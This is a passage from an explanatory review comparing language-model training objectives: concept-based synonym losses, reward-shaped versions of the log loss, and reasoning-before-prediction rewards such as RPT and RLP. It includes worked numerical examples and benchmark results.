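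4. The model's prediction also has to be in terms of concepts, so Conceptizer divides each token's probability equally among the concepts it belongs to. Llama 3.2 1B gives "safety" and "protection" 32% each. "Safety" belongs to 9 concepts and "protection" to 22, so they add 3.6% and 1.5% to concept 1450. With small amounts from other words, it has 5.2%.
5. The concept loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the prediction.

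In the first step, the ordinary log loss pushes the score of "safety" up by 0.68 and that of "protection" down by 0.32. The concept loss pushes both up, "safety" by 0.19 and "protection" by 0.02. "Protection" gains little because its probability is spread over many concepts.

The table shows the probabilities at the same place after 50,000 steps of training on web text.

| Training | "safety" | "protection" | "care" |
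|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 32.1% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary | 34.0% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Conceptizer | 25.5% | 42.1% | 1.9% |

Although a single ordinary training step on "safety" lowers the probability of "protection", the full ordinary training run raised it, and by more than it raised the probability of "safety". This fits the defenders' argument that the effect of training on one position is weak evidence about the effect of training on many. Conceptizer moved more probability to "protection", but most of it came from the observed word. The four acceptable words together had 71.4% of the probability with Conceptizer and 75.8% after ordinary training. In Falcon3 1B the total was 47.4% with Conceptizer and 76.6% without it, but in Qwen2.5 1.5B it was 75.7% with it and 67.4% without.

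This is only one phrase, from the training text, but the design of the loss gives some reason to expect such results. Every token in concept 1450 also belongs to at least one other concept, so no prediction can give the concept more than 50%, well below its 68.7% target. Such overlap makes the main concept's target unreachable at 58% of the training positions that Conceptizer uses in Llama.

On unseen text, Conceptizer raised the probability of acceptable words. For Llama 3.2 1B, the typical probability of the observed word at the selected positions was 0.27%, compared with 0.10% after ordinary training. The total for its synonyms was 0.46%, compared with 0.22% after ordinary training and 0.31% after training with random synonym sets. But perplexity over all tokens was worse, at 19.3 compared with 17.9 after ordinary training.

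The weight given to the selected positions probably explains part of the increase here too. These positions make up only about 0.2% of the text, but Zheng and Shani average the concept loss separately before adding it to the log loss. Each selected position therefore has roughly 250 to 400 times the weight in the concept loss that an ordinary token has in the log loss.

Across nine models, Conceptizer improved scores on science questions by 0.5 to 1.9 points over ordinary training and beat random synonym sets on most models. It made no consistent difference to commonsense reasoning. When Zheng and Shani put the extra weight on the observed word alone, the model gave the synonyms less probability but did about as well on the downstream tests. The gains on science questions are therefore weak evidence that crediting other words helps.

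### Names, pronouns and false alternatives

None of these four papers measured hallucination or errors based on people's names. Zhang and colleagues did not test free writing, and Iyer and Shani did not evaluate demographic bias.

The methods would also leave unchanged the targets most relevant to false associations and hallucination. Zheng and Shani exclude proper nouns, so the target after "Ilse Brandt was born in" would still be "Vienna" alone. The pronoun after "The nurse said that" would keep its one-hot target too, since these methods apply only to nouns, verbs and adjectives. Even among the 2.33 million occurrences that Zheng and Shani collect, the judge found no synonyms for about a fifth, mostly names, codes and specialised terms such as "insulin".

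Extending concept sets to names could make matters worse. If a set contained both "Vienna" and "Hamburg", the summed loss would be zero for a model that was certain of "Vienna", even if the next word in the text was "Hamburg". The model would learn only to name a suitable city.

Some of the existing sets already have this problem. Iyer and colleagues give "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms for "cake", so augmentation can turn a true sentence about a cake into a false one about a pie. In an example from Iyer and Shani, a dictionary synonym turns the coach in "The tired coach ran home" into a bus. Iyer and colleagues also report that after "This word has appeared in 53", the ordinary model predicts variants of "articles", while the concept models also predict "searches", "episodes" and "cases". They take this as a sign of broader understanding, but if the word appeared in 53 articles, "53 episodes"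 would be false.

The critics' remedy could strengthen the kind of false association it is supposed to prevent. Iyer and colleagues warn that concepts could end up "amplifying spurious associations or stereotypes". For example, if a language model treated "nurse" and "woman" as interchangeable in some sentence, the loss would directly reward that association. Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning about sets that models create without human input.

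### The log loss as a reward

A different approach starts from the observation that the log loss is already a kind of reward. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more than average. Wu and colleagues imagine that the model picks the next word at random according to its probabilities. The average push on the score of word $i$ is then

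$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for picking that word and $\bar r$ is the average reward. They show that the log loss corresponds to a reward of $1/p$ for the observed word, where $p$ is its probability, and 0 for every other word.

In the nurse example, the next word is "he", which has a probability of 0.3, so picking it gets a reward of 3.33. The model picks it 30% of the time, so the average reward is 1. The push on "he" is $0.3 \times (3.33 - 1) = 0.7$, and the push on "she" is $0.6 \times (0 - 1) = -0.6$. Both are exactly the same as with the log loss.

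Wu and colleagues then changed the reward for the observed word to

$$r = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{(1-p)^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary log loss. A negative $\beta$ raises the reward and concentrates the model's probabilities, while a positive $\beta$ lowers the reward and spreads the probabilities out. Separate runs added either a reward of 0.1 for each of the other words in the model's 100 most likely or a penalty of 0.1 for each word outside them. The table applies some of these rewards to the nurse example.

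| Reward | Push on "she" | Push on "he" | Push on "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.10 |
| Sharper, $\beta = -0.25$ | −0.67 | +0.78 | −0.11 |
| Flatter, $\beta = 0.5$ | −0.49 | +0.57 | −0.08 |
| Log loss, plus 0.1 for likely alternatives | −0.58 | +0.68 | −0.10 |

These changes are small. If the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the updates from the sharper reward balance when the model's probabilities are about 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09.

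The models had 1 to 20 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens, and three of them were then trained on another 100 billion in a second stage. Final perplexity was similar for all the rewards. The sharper reward gave the best results on knowledge and reasoning in the second stage, and was a better starting point for later reinforcement learning on mathematics. The flatter reward had no consistent advantage. Crediting likely alternatives, which is closest to what the critics want, gave uncertain results on knowledge and made little difference to reasoning.

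The critics would have expected the flatter reward or the credit for alternatives to do best. But the credit was so small that the test gives little evidence about larger amounts. Also, the benchmarks measure how many answers are right, so they cannot show whether the sharper models made up more answers when they lacked the information.

### Reasoning before the next word

Reinforcement Pre-Training, a method from Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), has a model write out its reasoning before it predicts the next token. The model makes eight attempts at each position. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matches the start of the observed continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. In one published example, the model considers "examples", "steps" and "methods" as continuations of "we can go over some". All three fit, but only a match with the original text earns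 the reward, so the method doesn't answer the complaint that training treats other suitable words as errors.

It also lacks a useful property of the log loss. If the right probabilities after "The nurse said that" are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model that answers in those proportions earns an average of $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$. A model that always answers "she" earns 0.60. A match reward favours the single most likely answer, much like a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". (The sum of probabilities in the PretrainRL argument about shoes has the same form.)

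Dong and colleagues tried a variant that gave a wrong token a smaller reward, equal to the probability the model assigned to it. The results were about the same.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward that avoids this problem. They compare the probability of the observed word with and without the reasoning:

$$r = \log p(\text{observed word} \mid \text{context, reasoning}) - \log \bar p(\text{observed word} \mid \text{context})$$

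Here $\bar p$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. Averaged over the text, the reward equals how much the reasoning reduces log loss. The table compares the two rewards, assuming the copy already has the right probabilities for the nurse sentences.

| Probabilities after reasoning ("she", "he", "they") | Average match reward | Average RLP reward |
|---|---|---|
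| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.53 | −0.10 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.59 | −0.96 |

Reasoning that only makes the model more confident raises the match reward and lowers the RLP reward. To increase the RLP reward, the reasoning has to make better use of the context. For example, if an earlier sentence introduced the nurse as David, and the reasoning uses this to raise the probability of "he" from 0.3 to 0.9, the reward is 1.10. RLP could therefore help with shortcuts of this kind.

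### What the reasoning rewards achieved

Dong and colleagues started from a model with 14 billion weights that had already learned to reason, and trained it on the hard-to-predict tokens in 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. On the broadest set of test positions in similar text, the trained model predicted the next token correctly 45.1% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the original model predicting without reasoning. On the hardest set, the figures were 23.8% and 20.4%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the score with reasoning rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

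Continuing the original model's training on the same texts with ordinary next-word prediction lowered its score on a set of reasoning questions from 51.2% to 10.7%, while Reinforcement Pre-Training raised it to 56.3%. The drop is probably not a fair measure of the log loss, because the model had learned to write long chains of reasoning and training on plain solutions may have disrupted this.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues started from a small base model and an unfinished version of a larger one. The table gives average scores on mathematics and science tests before and after the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

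| Model and training | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, more next-word prediction | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron 12B, next-word prediction | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron 12B, RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

Nemotron's early gain from RLP shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after later training. This suggests that much of what RLP taught was the habit of reasoning before answering, which later training also teaches. RLP still kept an advantage, and extra computation does not explain it. In another comparison, RLP on 170 million tokens averaged 43.4, while next-word prediction with the same amount of computation, spread over 6 billion tokens, averaged 38.0. RLP also beat the match reward, 42.9 to 35.7, when both methods rewarded the same number of tokens.

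These scores count right answers and do not separate invented facts from other errors. Neither study tested whether its models guess from names. Reasoning can't supply a birthplace that a model has never learned, but the two rewards would affect a guess about Ilse Brandt differently. If 90.2% of the people called Brandt come from Vienna, a model earns the largest average match reward by always answering "Vienna". Under RLP, reasoning that raised the model's confidence in Vienna from 90.2% to 99% would earn −0.14 on average, so RLP would discourage the extra confidence but leave the original 90.2% in place.
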